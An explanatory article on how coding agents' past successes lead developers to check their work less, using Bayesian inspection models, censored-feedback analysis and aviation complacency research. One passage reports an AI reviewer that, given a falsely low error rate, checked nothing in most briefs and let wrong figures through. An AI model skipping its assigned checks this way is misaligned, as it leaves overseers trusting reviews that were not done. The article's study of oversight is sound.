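# How coding agents' past successes lower the scrutiny developers give their work

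## What developers check, and four reasons they may come to check less

Coding agents are AI systems that plan and make changes to software by themselves, running commands and editing files. Their use has spread fast. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did. Developers remain responsible for what the agents produce, so they check the work before it takes effect. There is growing evidence that they check less of it after the agent has been mostly right for months.

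In her first week with a coding agent, a developer who works on a billing service might ask it to fix a rounding error in the invoices. The agent changes 40 lines in three files. She reads all 40, checks the neighbouring functions to see what else depends on them, and runs the tests herself. Seven months and several hundred changes later, the agent submits a 400-line change. She reads its one-paragraph summary, sees that the tests pass, and approves the change.

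She is invented, but real developers describe the same drift. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer with 25 years of experience, writes in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that as coding agents have become more reliable, he has stopped reviewing every line they write, even for software that other people will depend on. He feels guilty about not reviewing all of it.

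### The permission prompt and the pull request

A developer can check a coding agent both during its work and after it. During the work, the developer checks it through permission prompts, in which the agent asks for approval before it runs a command or edits a file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network.

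Developers check an agent's finished work by reviewing a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that someone normally examines before the changes join the project. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a reviewer can leave a general comment, approve the changes or request more work, and a project's administrators can require approvals before anyone merges the code. If they do, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the required approval must come from someone other than the person who set GitHub's own agent to work.

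A developer can reread a pull request or ask a colleague about it before any fault in it takes effect, but a command runs as soon as she approves it. If she approves a clean-up script aimed at the wrong database, the invoices are gone, and the pull request she opens an hour later may still contain a flawless rounding fix. An agent that reads a file of passwords can likewise expose them without leaving any trace in the code. Wu and colleagues describe code review as inspecting finished work, and approving an action as predicting its effects, often in the middle of other work. Code review can still be the more important check, because a bad command usually does its damage once, whereas a fault that slips through a pull request can overcharge customers for months.

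Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Among respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a gap small enough to be chance. The respondents reported their own habits, and approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance may be sensible. Still, the result means that evidence about how carefully developers review code cannot substitute for evidence about how carefully they approve actions, or vice versa.

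Companies are also handing parts of both checkpoints to software. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several Anthropic plans have started in a mode where an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, unless the user has chosen otherwise (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The following month, GitHub introduced a setting, off by default, that lets its AI reviewer's approvals count towards a project's approval requirement (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). A developer may therefore answer far fewer prompts this winter than last without having decided how much to trust the agent.

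### Trust, reliance, scrutiny and approval

Discussions of this subject often confuse trust, reliance, scrutiny and approval. Trust is the developer's belief about how likely the agent is to have done a given job correctly. Reliance is her choice to hand the agent the job and act on the result. Scrutiny is the effort she spends looking for faults, and approval is the verdict she gives at the end. The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on industrial and aviation machinery. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* treats trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs, and reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own abilities also affect what they do.

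Each of the four can change while the others stay the same. Suppose the agent makes no errors in a difficult month. The developer now trusts it more and expects its next change to be right, but company rules require her to read every line that touches payments, so she delegates, reads and approves exactly as before. Suppose instead that a colleague leaves and she gives the agent the colleague's database work. She now relies on the agent for more, but she trusts it no more than before, reads its changes as closely and sends back about as many.

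On another day she has a train to catch, so she skims a change and approves it, as she would have after a full reading. Her scrutiny has dropped, but her opinion of the agent and her verdict are unchanged. Then her manager assigns a run of easy tasks. More of the agent's changes deserve approval, so her approval rate, the share of her reviews that end in approval, rises even though she reviews them as carefully as before.

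Approvals are therefore a poor measure of trust, though they are easy to count and researchers have often used them as one. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, reviewed the software engineering literature and found that researchers rarely define trust and, in work on AI assistants, end up equating it with how likely a developer is to accept generated code. They object that acceptance also depends on time pressure, the task and what happens if the code is wrong. They add that many developers use AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy. The problem extends beyond software. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers separate well-judged trust from well-judged reliance in theory but measure the two in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow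 a machine's predictions.

Written comments are a closer measure of scrutiny. In *Habituation at the Gate*, a study of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) counted reviewers' comments on particular lines separately from their verdicts. But comments are still only indirect evidence of effort. A silent approval, meaning one without any written comment, may come from a reviewer who studied the change for an hour and found nothing to object to, or from one who never opened the files.

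### Four explanations for falling scrutiny

The billing developer may read less in her seventh month than in her first week because the agent has improved. If it used to leave a fault in one change out of ten and now leaves one in two hundred, an hour of reading turns up far fewer faults. This reason to skim does not depend on her history with the agent, since a competent colleague who joined yesterday and knew those figures would have it too. The explanation is hard to exclude because vendors keep releasing better versions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents in their study received updates during the months they examined. They had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not rule out that reviewers approved more of the code because it was better.

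The agent may also have stayed the same while she learned how good it is. In the first week she had no track record for it, meaning no successes or failures she had observed herself, and she read its work closely partly to build one. By now she may know that it handles invoice layouts well and gets time zones wrong, and she can focus her checking accordingly. Willison gives a similar reason when he says he expects Claude Code to get certain standard pieces of web programming right because it has done so repeatedly. He compares it to another team in a large company. He would use that team's image-resizing service based on its documentation and read the code only if something seemed broken.

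He acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Unlike a team of people, an agent has no professional reputation to protect and cannot answer for its mistakes, so the argument rests mostly on its track record. Probability theory can be used to calculate fairly exactly how much less checking a clean record can justify.

Developers may also check less out of habit, without reassessing the risk. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated event, and it is worrying because the response to dangerous events weakens along with the response to harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that many users approve prompts by reflex. This is plausible, but the two figures do not establish it. As Anthropic grants, most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so even attentive users could approve 97%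 of them. A plan also gives users much more to disagree with, including matters of taste. Laboratory research on automation complacency, in which people check a reliable machine less often than some justified standard requires, is relevant to whether developers approve prompts by reflex.

Developers may also check less because there is too much to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate.

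Reviewing an agent's code is burdensome for reasons besides its volume. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said the code was harder to understand because they had not written it. They also felt they had to review it all again after each fix, in case the agent had changed other parts. A developer in this position may skim the code despite her misgivings, even if she trusts the agent no more than she did at first. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

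If the vendor replaced the agent with a worse one and said so, a developer who had been skimming because the agent was good, or because she had learned that it was good, would have a reason to read carefully again. One who approved its work out of habit might keep doing so. An overloaded developer would want to read more but still lack the time. A shorter queue would help her, but it would do little for the developer who approves out of habit.

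In everyday work, the four causes are seldom easy to test separately, and they reinforce one another. Better agents produce more code, which lengthens the review queue. Developers with a long queue read less carefully and catch fewer faults, so the agent's track record can come to look better than its work really is. At the company that He and colleagues studied, stronger models arrived in the same months as the heavier review load. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat. The code may have been good enough to need less review, or some of its faults may not have surfaced yet.

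Most of the available data show the combined effect of the four explanations without showing how much each contributes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article about a February 2026 study by Anthropic, links the steady lengthening of Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work to a combination of growing trust among experienced users, more ambitious tasks and a better product. In the same study, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users granted it more autonomy. This difference could have a similar mixture of causes. Yu and colleagues weigh learning, workload and habit against each other and favour habit under a growing workload, but that conclusion is less certain because the agents may also have improved.

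### Calibrated trust

Whether the billing developer is making a mistake depends first on whether her trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches the agent's reliability on the kind of task at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. Her trust can match the agent's average performance and still be wrong for the change in front of her, for example if she stops reading the agent's time-zone code because she has seen the agent succeed with two hundred invoice layouts.

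Calibration lets a developer judge how likely a fault is, but sensible scrutiny also depends on how much harm the fault would do. One of the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* said of prototypes, "I'm okay with letting the agent just run wild." Errors matter less in a prototype, even if the agent is no more reliable there. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about a patch that repairs a failing test. A developer who reads the patch before accepting it can catch a flaw herself. If the agent commits the same patch without review, a subtle flaw goes unnoticed until the software fails in use. The severity of that failure then becomes the main concern, so committing without review requires stronger evidence about the agent.

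Trust can also be right by luck. Baltes and colleagues take from philosophy a distinction between well-grounded trust, which matches how trustworthy the other party really is, and justified trust, which rests on good evidence. If a developer stops reading an agent's code after three successes and the agent happens to be excellent, the developer's trust is well-grounded but not justified. Willison sees a similar danger in his own practice. Each time a model writes correct code while he isn't watching closely, he becomes a little more likely to trust it at the wrong moment later. He calls this an element of the "normalization of deviance".

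The central question is whether developers who check less are responding rationally to the evidence they have gathered or misplacing their trust. This is difficult to answer because coding agents fail rarely and without clear warning. A developer can see hundreds of good changes and still have little idea which of the next hundred she should read.

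## Theory: how much checking a clean record justifies

The billing developer has merged several hundred of the agent's changes and remembers no serious fault in any of them. Using Bayesian statistics, a method for revising beliefs as evidence comes in, the developer can estimate from that record how likely the next change is to fail. The developer can then decide whether to read the change by weighing the time it would take against the likelihood and harm of a failure.

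The simplest calculation assumes that the agent never gets better or worse, so every change has the same probability p of containing a fault that matters. It also assumes that faults in different changes are independent, and that the developer eventually learns whether each change was sound. None of these three assumptions holds for coding agents, and dropping the last one changes the result most.

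### From a clean record to a probability

Before seeing any of the agent's work, the developer might start with a uniform prior, treating every failure rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of n clean changes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks quickly as n grows if p is large. An agent that fails half the time would produce ten clean changes in a row about once in a thousand attempts, while one that fails 1% of the time would do so about nine times out of ten. A clean run therefore makes high values of p hard to believe.

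Multiplying the prior by this chance and rescaling the result gives the developer's new beliefs about p. Under these beliefs, the average value of p is 1/(n + 2), a formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. This average starts at 50% and falls to about 8% after ten clean changes and about 1% after a hundred. Because most of the fall comes early, a developer learning about an unchanging agent has good reason to check less in the first weeks, but much less reason to reduce checking further in the seventh month.

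The average doesn't show how uncertain the developer still is. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed surgeons who were reporting operations with no complications. After n operations without a given complication, the upper 95% limit on its probability is still about 3/n, provided n is above 30. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. A uniform prior leads to almost the same limit. After a hundred clean changes, the developer's best estimate of the failure rate is 1%, but she can't rule out 3%.

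Researchers use the same arithmetic to describe how people's trust in machines develops. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, keep separate tallies of a robot's successes and failures and predict that a person's trust will equal the successes' share of the total. If both tallies start at one and every outcome adds one, this is the uniform-prior model. Guo and Yang let the amount each success or failure adds vary from person to person. They fitted the model to 39 people who each completed 100 trials with drones that sometimes misjudged threats, and it predicted reported trust better than two earlier models. Failures usually weighed more than successes. Some participants' trust fluctuated in ways the model did not predict, and a few hardly trusted the drones at any point.

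### When an inspection pays

Whether to read the next change depends on more than p. Let L be the loss that the developer averts if she catches a fault before merging, d the chance that an inspection catches a fault that is there, and c the cost of inspecting. If she merges the change unread, her expected loss is p × L. If she inspects it first, she pays c and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L through faults she misses. Inspecting is the cheaper course when

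p × d × L > c.

Suppose reading a change takes $40 of her time and catches half of all faults. A fault in an internal sales report would cost $2,000, so she should read changes to the report as long as p is above 4%. After 24 clean changes, her estimate falls to 1/26, or 3.8%, and she can merge the next one unread. A fault in the code that charges customers' cards would cost $200,000, so the threshold is 0.04%, and she needs about 2,500 clean changes before she can stop reading them. With these values of c and d, n clean changes justify skipping inspection wherever a fault would cost less than $80 × (n + 2). If she has seen 300 clean changes in her seven months, she can skip inspection where a fault would cost up to about $24,000.

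Stopping after 24 changes can be reasonable even though the upper 95% limit on p is then still about 12%. The expected loss is proportional to p, so a decision about the next change should use the average of p. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how using a cautious limit can make a conclusion less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When the three statisticians used the upper limit for the test's false-positive rate, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, compared with 5.3% when they used the average.

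A company that wants to drop review for a whole category of work, and to defend that decision to others, has a better reason to use the upper limit on the fault rate. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) considers a case where a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find a fault and ten minutes to repair it, while a fault that escapes takes up ten hours. Checking takes more time than it saves once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty. A reviewer would need 352 clean audits to show with 95% confidence that an AI system has reached that level, but only 117 if they went by the average estimate of the fault rate.

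Reviewers can also vary how thoroughly they read a change. Lijo lets the reviewer choose how many minutes to spend and assumes that the chance of missing a fault falls exponentially with time. The best checking time then rises with the logarithm of the error rate. With the same costs, a reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft when one in ten is faulty, but less than one minute when one in a hundred is. A careful reviewer may therefore be right to cut checking time by more than 90%. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still have a fault that the reviewer missed. Until the error rate falls below 0.85%, a better AI system saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce faults in the final work.

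Three of the four explanations for falling scrutiny change a term in the inequality. A better agent lowers p, a clean record lowers the developer's estimate of p, and overload raises c, the cost of reading a change. If other work doubles the value of her time, so that reading a change costs $80, she needs 11 clean changes for the sales report instead of 24, even though she trusts the agent no more than before. Habituation changes none of the terms, so the model can help to identify it.

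The size of L depends on who bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs effort against personal gains and losses, while the employer attaches different values to success and failure. Although the workers in the model make no errors of judgement, some delegate so much and verify so little that the employer is worse off than without AI. A fault in the card-charging code might cost the billing company $200,000 and give the developer an unpleasant week that she would pay $2,000 to avoid. She would be satisfied with 24 clean changes, while her employer would want about 2,500.

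### What the developer believed beforehand

The uniform prior is convenient but hard to defend. As Winkler and colleagues note, it puts half of its weight on failure rates above 50%, and few developers would keep using an agent if they thought that likely. They recommend a prior that reflects what the person knows. The usual way to express one is as *a* failures in *a* + *b* imagined earlier changes. After *n* clean changes, the estimate of *p* is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The uniform prior is equivalent to one failure in two imagined changes.

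| Starting belief, as imagined experience | Initial estimate of p | Clean changes needed if L = $2,000 | Clean changes needed if L = $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 2 changes (uniform prior) | 50% | 24 | 2,499 |
| Half a failure in 1 change (the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice) | 50% | 12 | 1,250 |
| 1 failure in 10 changes | 10% | 16 | 2,491 |
| 10 failures in 100 changes | 10% | 151 | 24,901 |
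| 1 failure in 100 changes | 1% | 0 | 2,401 |

At low stakes, a good reputation can replace a track record. A developer with sound reasons to expect one failure in a hundred need not inspect even the first change to the sales report. For the payment code, the same reputation reduces the 2,500 changes she must inspect by only about 100. How firmly she holds her expectation matters more there. Two developers may both expect a 10% failure rate, but if one has seen ten failures in a hundred changes and the other is half guessing, the first needs about ten times as much clean evidence.

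Winkler and colleagues show how much a prior can change the estimated upper limit on a risk. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast dye for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the reaction rate at 1.8%. Doctors who expect the new dye to resemble the old one, which harmed 0.15% of patients, would put it at 0.11%. Whether that much confidence is reasonable depends on how similar the dyes are. Similarly, a developer who relies on a colleague's good experience with a coding agent assumes that the colleague's work resembles her own.

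### Faults that nobody sees

In the calculations above, a clean change has no fault, but developers remember a change as clean if nobody has found a fault in it yet. If 5% of an agent's changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of the faults, they see failures in 3% of changes. If they catch only 20%, they see failures in 1%, so checking less makes the agent's record look better. This is called censored feedback, where evidence of failures is missing unless people look for them or the failures do visible harm.

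A developer who takes such a record at face value can do the arithmetic correctly and still end up not checking at all. Suppose a full reading costs $40 and catches 60% of faults, a glance costs $5 and catches 20%, and a fault costs $2,000. At the true failure rate of 5%, a full reading averts an expected loss of $60, so it is the best choice and leaves her $20 better off than not looking. But her full readings have found faults in only 3% of changes. At that rate, a full reading would avert an expected loss of only $36, so she switches to glancing. Her glances find faults in 1% of changes. At that rate, a glance would avert an expected loss of $4, less than the $5 it costs, so she stops looking.

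To correct for this, she has to allow for faults she would not have noticed. The chance that a change appears clean is then 1 − dp instead of 1 − p, where d is the chance that she would notice a fault. Suppose she merges 100 changes unread, and a fault in any of them has a 20% chance of causing trouble she would hear about. If she hears of none, her 95% upper limit on p is about 15%. If she knew that all 100 were free of faults, the limit would be about 3%. To reach 3% from unread merges alone, she would need about 500 of them without hearing of any trouble, so each one gives her about a fifth as much evidence as a change whose outcome she knows.

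In the worked example, if the developer's only evidence is her own inspections, which catch half of the faults, she needs 49 clean inspections for the sales report instead of 24, and about 5,000 for the payment code instead of 2,500. With a uniform prior, she should then keep inspecting until the number of clean inspections is roughly L/c, whatever the catch rate. A careless inspection is less worth making, but it is also weaker evidence that the agent is reliable, and these two effects cancel.

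Her record is more complete for some kinds of fault than for others. She will find out about a change that crashes the billing service whether or not she read it, but she may never find out about one that applies last year's tax rate to a few foreign customers. So her record is good evidence about crashes but poor evidence about invoice errors that are easy to miss.

Computer scientists study a version of this problem under the name "apple tasting", because a sorter who throws an apple away never learns how it tasted. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a learner who labels cases one after another and sees the true label only after answering "1". For a developer, answering "1" corresponds to opening the change and reading it. The paper shows that, for some problems a learner with full feedback could master after a fixed number of mistakes, this learner's mistakes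 keep growing in proportion to the square root of the number of cases.

A false track record can let errors through even without habituation or fatigue. Lijo had one AI model review financial briefs drafted by another, with a set price for each figure it looked up and each error it missed. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew this, it looked up figures in all 40 briefs and missed no errors. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling the model to treat the stated record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer was following costs written into its instructions, so the experiment is little evidence about human reviewers.

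### New versions and unfamiliar work

A long clean record can also make a developer slow to recognize that the agent has changed. Suppose that after 300 clean changes the vendor installs a version that fails one time in ten. Even if the developer notices every failure, if she keeps adding to the same tally she will need about 185 more changes, including about 18 failures, before her estimate of p rises above 4% again.

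Girshick's *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (1948) addresses the same difficulty in factories. Under its plan, inspectors check a sample of the output, count the defects, and switch to full inspection once the count reaches a limit that rises with the number of items sampled. This saves work, but after a long stretch with few defects, the count is so far below the limit that a lot of bad product can pass before full inspection begins. Girshick's partial remedy is a second, lower limit. When the count falls to that limit, the inspectors start again from zero, which caps how much past quality can delay full inspection.

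A Bayesian can get a similar effect by discounting old evidence. Suppose the developer has seen 200 clean changes from the old version and counts each as a tenth of a clean change from the new one. She then starts with the equivalent of 20 clean changes, estimates p at 4.5%, and needs four more before she can stop reading changes to the sales report. If she considers the old record irrelevant, she needs 24.

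Because vendors can alter an agent without her noticing, she might instead reduce the weight of all her earlier evidence by 2% with each new change. Her record could then never count for more than 50 changes, and her estimate of p would never fall below about 1.9%. She could leave the sales report unread indefinitely, but even after ten thousand successes she would have to keep reading any change in which a fault could cost more than about $4,200.

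People seem to discount old evidence without being told to, often heavily. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with help from an automated adviser. After each decision, the students learned whether the advice had been correct and estimated the chance that the next advice would be correct. In every condition, a Bayesian model that weighs all past experience equally best described no more than 9% of the students who had a clear best model. The model that did best overall gives recent outcomes more weight, and switches to weighting them even more heavily when they differ sharply from older ones.

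People who learn this way should react quickly when an agent gets worse. But these students saw the correct answer every time. Guo and Yang's model also assumes that outcomes are available immediately, which they list as a limitation. Relying on recent results helps a developer less when her last twenty "successes" are merges she never opened.

Evidence from one kind of task also loses value on another. Two hundred successful invoice layouts call on much the same skill, so they tell us less about the agent than two hundred independent tests would. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who has only weak evidence and cannot rule out that the success of one run depends on the success of others. Under the most cautious beliefs that fit the evidence, further failure-free runs eventually lower the assessor's confidence, because a very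 long clean run begins to look like the same test passing repeatedly.

A record on short tasks also doesn't carry over directly to long ones. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step spoils the result, it will fail at 18% of 20-step tasks. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often a user should confirm the steps of such a task. In its model, once the chance of getting a step right falls to 70%, errors compound so quickly that the best schedule has a checkpoint at nearly every step. The billing developer's early experience with 40-line changes is therefore a weak basis for approving a 400-line change without reading it.

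### Why some inspection should stay random

In 1943 H. F. Dodge of the Bell Telephone system published an inspection rule for factories. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the rule: the inspector examines every unit until a set number in a row have been sound, then examines only a fraction until a defect turns up, and then goes back to examining every unit. The billing developer's history with her agent resembles the first half of the rule, except that she stopped checking entirely instead of continuing to check a fraction of the work.

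The inequality p × d × L > c counts the fault that an inspection might catch but ignores what the developer learns from the result. If an agent fails 10% of the time and a developer catches half of its faults, she has a 29% chance of finding nothing in the first 24 changes. If she takes that as proof that the changes were sound and stops reading, she can no longer learn from inspections that she was lucky. An occasional inspection can be worth more than the immediate loss it averts, because it may correct a misjudgment that would otherwise affect hundreds of later merges.

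The longer a developer goes without checking an agent's work, the stronger the reason to check it. *A Bayes Approach to a Quality Control Model* (Girshick and Rubin, 1952) studies a production process that can slip from a good state into a bad one with known probability. In this model, the best rule is to act once the probability of being in the bad state passes a critical value. If each code change carries a 1% chance that an update or a shift in the work has made the agent worse, the chance that this has happened after 50 unread changes is nearly 40%. A developer who was right to stop reading the agent's changes may therefore need to start again later, even without having seen a failure.

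Developers naturally read the changes that look risky. This catches faults but gives a poor estimate of how common they are, because it yields no evidence about the changes that look safe. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that AI developers test whether their researchers still understand the work that AI systems produce for them, and advises choosing some of the audits at random so that the organisation can follow trends. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 90 audits if 5% would fail and 459 if 1% would. A modest random sample will reveal that an agent has become much worse, but it can easily miss a rise from one fault in 200 changes to one in 100.

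Random sampling also controls average quality better than the worst stretches. Girshick describes plans by Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz that keep the average share of defects below a set limit even when the production process is unstable, but defects can still cluster between samples. A billing team could meet its annual error target and still send out a disastrous batch of invoices in October. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) seeks a similar guarantee for AI systems, auditing as few decisions as possible while keeping the share of errors that go unaudited below a limit the user chooses. The main difficulty is again that nobody learns whether a decision was right unless someone audits it.

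### Telling rational updating from habit

A developer who updates her beliefs rationally reads less as clean changes accumulate, and so does one who has merely grown used to approving, so a fall in effort alone doesn't show which is happening. A sudden fall is no more informative than a gradual one, because rational checking can also stop abruptly. Under the inequality, a developer reads the 24th change to the sales report in full and skips the 25th. Huang and colleagues find that tiny differences in ability can determine whether rational workers verify at all. When Lijo told the AI reviewer the true error rate, 96% of its reviews checked either every figure or none, though average effort rose steadily with the rate. To distinguish updating from habit, researchers have to look at what else affects scrutiny.

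In the model, the clean record a developer needs before she can skip checking a change grows in proportion to the possible loss. After 300 clean changes, the billing developer may accept a new column in the sales report without reading the code, but she should still read anything that touches card payments. Habituation depends on repetition, so it would make her less attentive to both, especially if she reviews them on the same screen and approves them with the same button. Closer scrutiny of high-stakes changes is evidence against habituation, but it doesn't show that her estimate of p is right, because an overloaded developer might also save her effort for the payment code.

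A new version of the agent should also bring some scrutiny back. If the developer discounts the old version's record, her estimate of p jumps at the switch, then declines again as the new version succeeds. Habit would carry over unchanged, because the prompts and pull requests look the same. The size of the rebound depends on what she knows about the new version. If the vendor has published convincing evidence of improvement, a rational developer may barely increase her checking, so the absence of a rebound is weaker evidence of habit than a clear rebound is of updating.

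After a failure, the estimate of p roughly doubles, from 1/(n + 2) to 2/(n + 3). For a developer with 24 clean changes, it rises from 3.8% to 7.4%, and she should read the next 24 changes to the sales report. For a developer with 300 clean changes, it rises only from 0.33% to 0.66%. The loss above which she should inspect a change falls from about $24,000 to $12,000, but her treatment of the sales report does not change. Researchers who watched only low-stakes, routine changes could mistake her unchanged behavior for indifference to the failure. A habituated reviewer may also become more careful after an outage, so when and where a developer takes extra care is better evidence of updating than whether she does. A developer who updates her estimate should take extra care on similar tasks until new successes outweigh the failure.

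After a failure and a fix, the more cautious course is to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and to assume that the fix changed nothing, rather than start a new count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recounts this 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright on testing safety-critical software. If the agent fails on its fifth change, the developer then needs 44 more clean changes for the sales report, compared with 24 if she restarted the count.

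A developer can respond to stakes, new versions and failures exactly as she should under the model and still check too little, because most of the faults never appear in her record. Escaped defects, the faults that pass review, can be used to test for this. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who correctly believes that the agent has improved spends less time checking, and the share of changes with an escaped defect does not rise. A reviewer who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value can let ten times as many faults through. With Lijo's figures, that reviewer saves about 12 minutes on each draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra faults. A reviewer who thinks the error rate is ten times its true value loses only 7 minutes.

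Escaped defects should be measured per change, since an agent that triples a team's output could triple their total number without any fall in quality. Some increase in the rate may be justified if the agent has stayed the same while the developer has learned that it is better than she feared. Suppose 1% of its changes are faulty and she used to catch half of those. When she stops reading the changes, escaped defects rise from 0.5% to 1% of changes. For the sales report, this adds $10 of expected loss per change and saves $40 of her time. The increase counts against her only if the added loss is greater than the saving.

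Researchers can count only the escaped defects that someone eventually finds. If a team stops reading both old and new code, the count may stay flat while defects accumulate. A steady rate is therefore good evidence of rational updating only where someone examines a random sample of merged changes.

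## Laboratory studies of people monitoring reliable machines

Decades before coding agents existed, psychologists studied how people stop watching dependable machines. They focused mostly on pilots, whose job in an automated cockpit is largely to notice when the automation fails. Aviation safety staff already called lapses in this job "complacency", but they applied the term after something had gone wrong. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that a machine's steady performance could make people worse at catching its failures.

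### The flight simulator experiments

In two experiments, forty people did a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to keep the levels right. A computer routine monitored four engine gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 participants.

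Sixteen gauge faults occurred in every ten minutes of that experiment. When the routine detected a fault, a red light came on and the routine fixed the fault within four seconds. When the routine missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the drifting pointer and press a key. If the participant didn't, the gauge reset itself ten seconds after the fault began.

For six participants the routine always caught 14 of the 16 faults, a reliability of 87.5%. For another six it always caught nine, or 56%. For the other twelve it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told all the participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel.

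The difference between the constant-reliability and varying-reliability groups was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every later ten-minute block. Participants with the varying routine were soon catching more than 80% of its failures, while those with the constant routine caught about a third. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off to simulate a total breakdown. The constant-reliability group improved but never caught up, although the groups had been about equally good at the gauges when they practised by hand.

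To explain the gap, the researchers drew on psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. A person forms a view of a device when first encountering it, and each later encounter that goes the same way strengthens that view. When the routine keeps changing, the view never becomes fixed.

Bayesian updating offers another explanation. Someone who has seen a machine's reliability change has good reason to discount its record and keep watching, so the people with the varying routine may have been rational to stay vigilant. But it doesn't explain why the people supervising the 56% routine caught no larger a share of failures than those supervising the 87.5% routine, even though the 56% routine failed three and a half times as often.

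Part of the answer may be that participants saw a record that made the routines look more reliable than they were. The simulator confirmed a correct response at once, but a missed fault simply went away, so the experiment had censored feedback built into it. Someone who caught a third of the failures would have seen the 87.5% routine fail on about 4% of faults instead of 12.5%, and the 56% routine fail on about 15% instead of 44%. Even so, a supervisor ought to worry more about a machine that visibly fails 15% of the time than about one that visibly fails 4% of the time.

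A later repetition of the experiment, also with 24 people, makes the puzzle look less serious. The people with the constant 87.5% routine again did worst, but those with the constant 56% routine did about as well as those with a varying one. With six people in each condition, either experiment's result could be due to chance. The later result is consistent with people responding to the failures they see.

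### Attention and competing work

Parasuraman and colleagues found that when the gauges were the participants' only task, people detected the routine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. A good record therefore stopped people from watching only when they also had something else to do. One reason is the inspection threshold, under which checking is worthwhile only if the loss it is likely to prevent outweighs what the person gives up to check. A person with no other task gives up nothing by looking at a gauge, but a person steering with a joystick lets the target drift with every glance away.

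Paying less attention to an automated task can help people do some of their other work better. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, 18 people had one of the three tasks automated for ten minutes at a time. Their tracking improved when the computer took over the gauges or the fuel. The researchers also planted occasional oddities in the automated task, such as a slow drift of the target, and later asked participants which they had noticed. Participants supervised the computer loosely, reporting 50% of the oddities when it was tracking, 40% when it was watching the gauges and 25% when it was managing the fuel.

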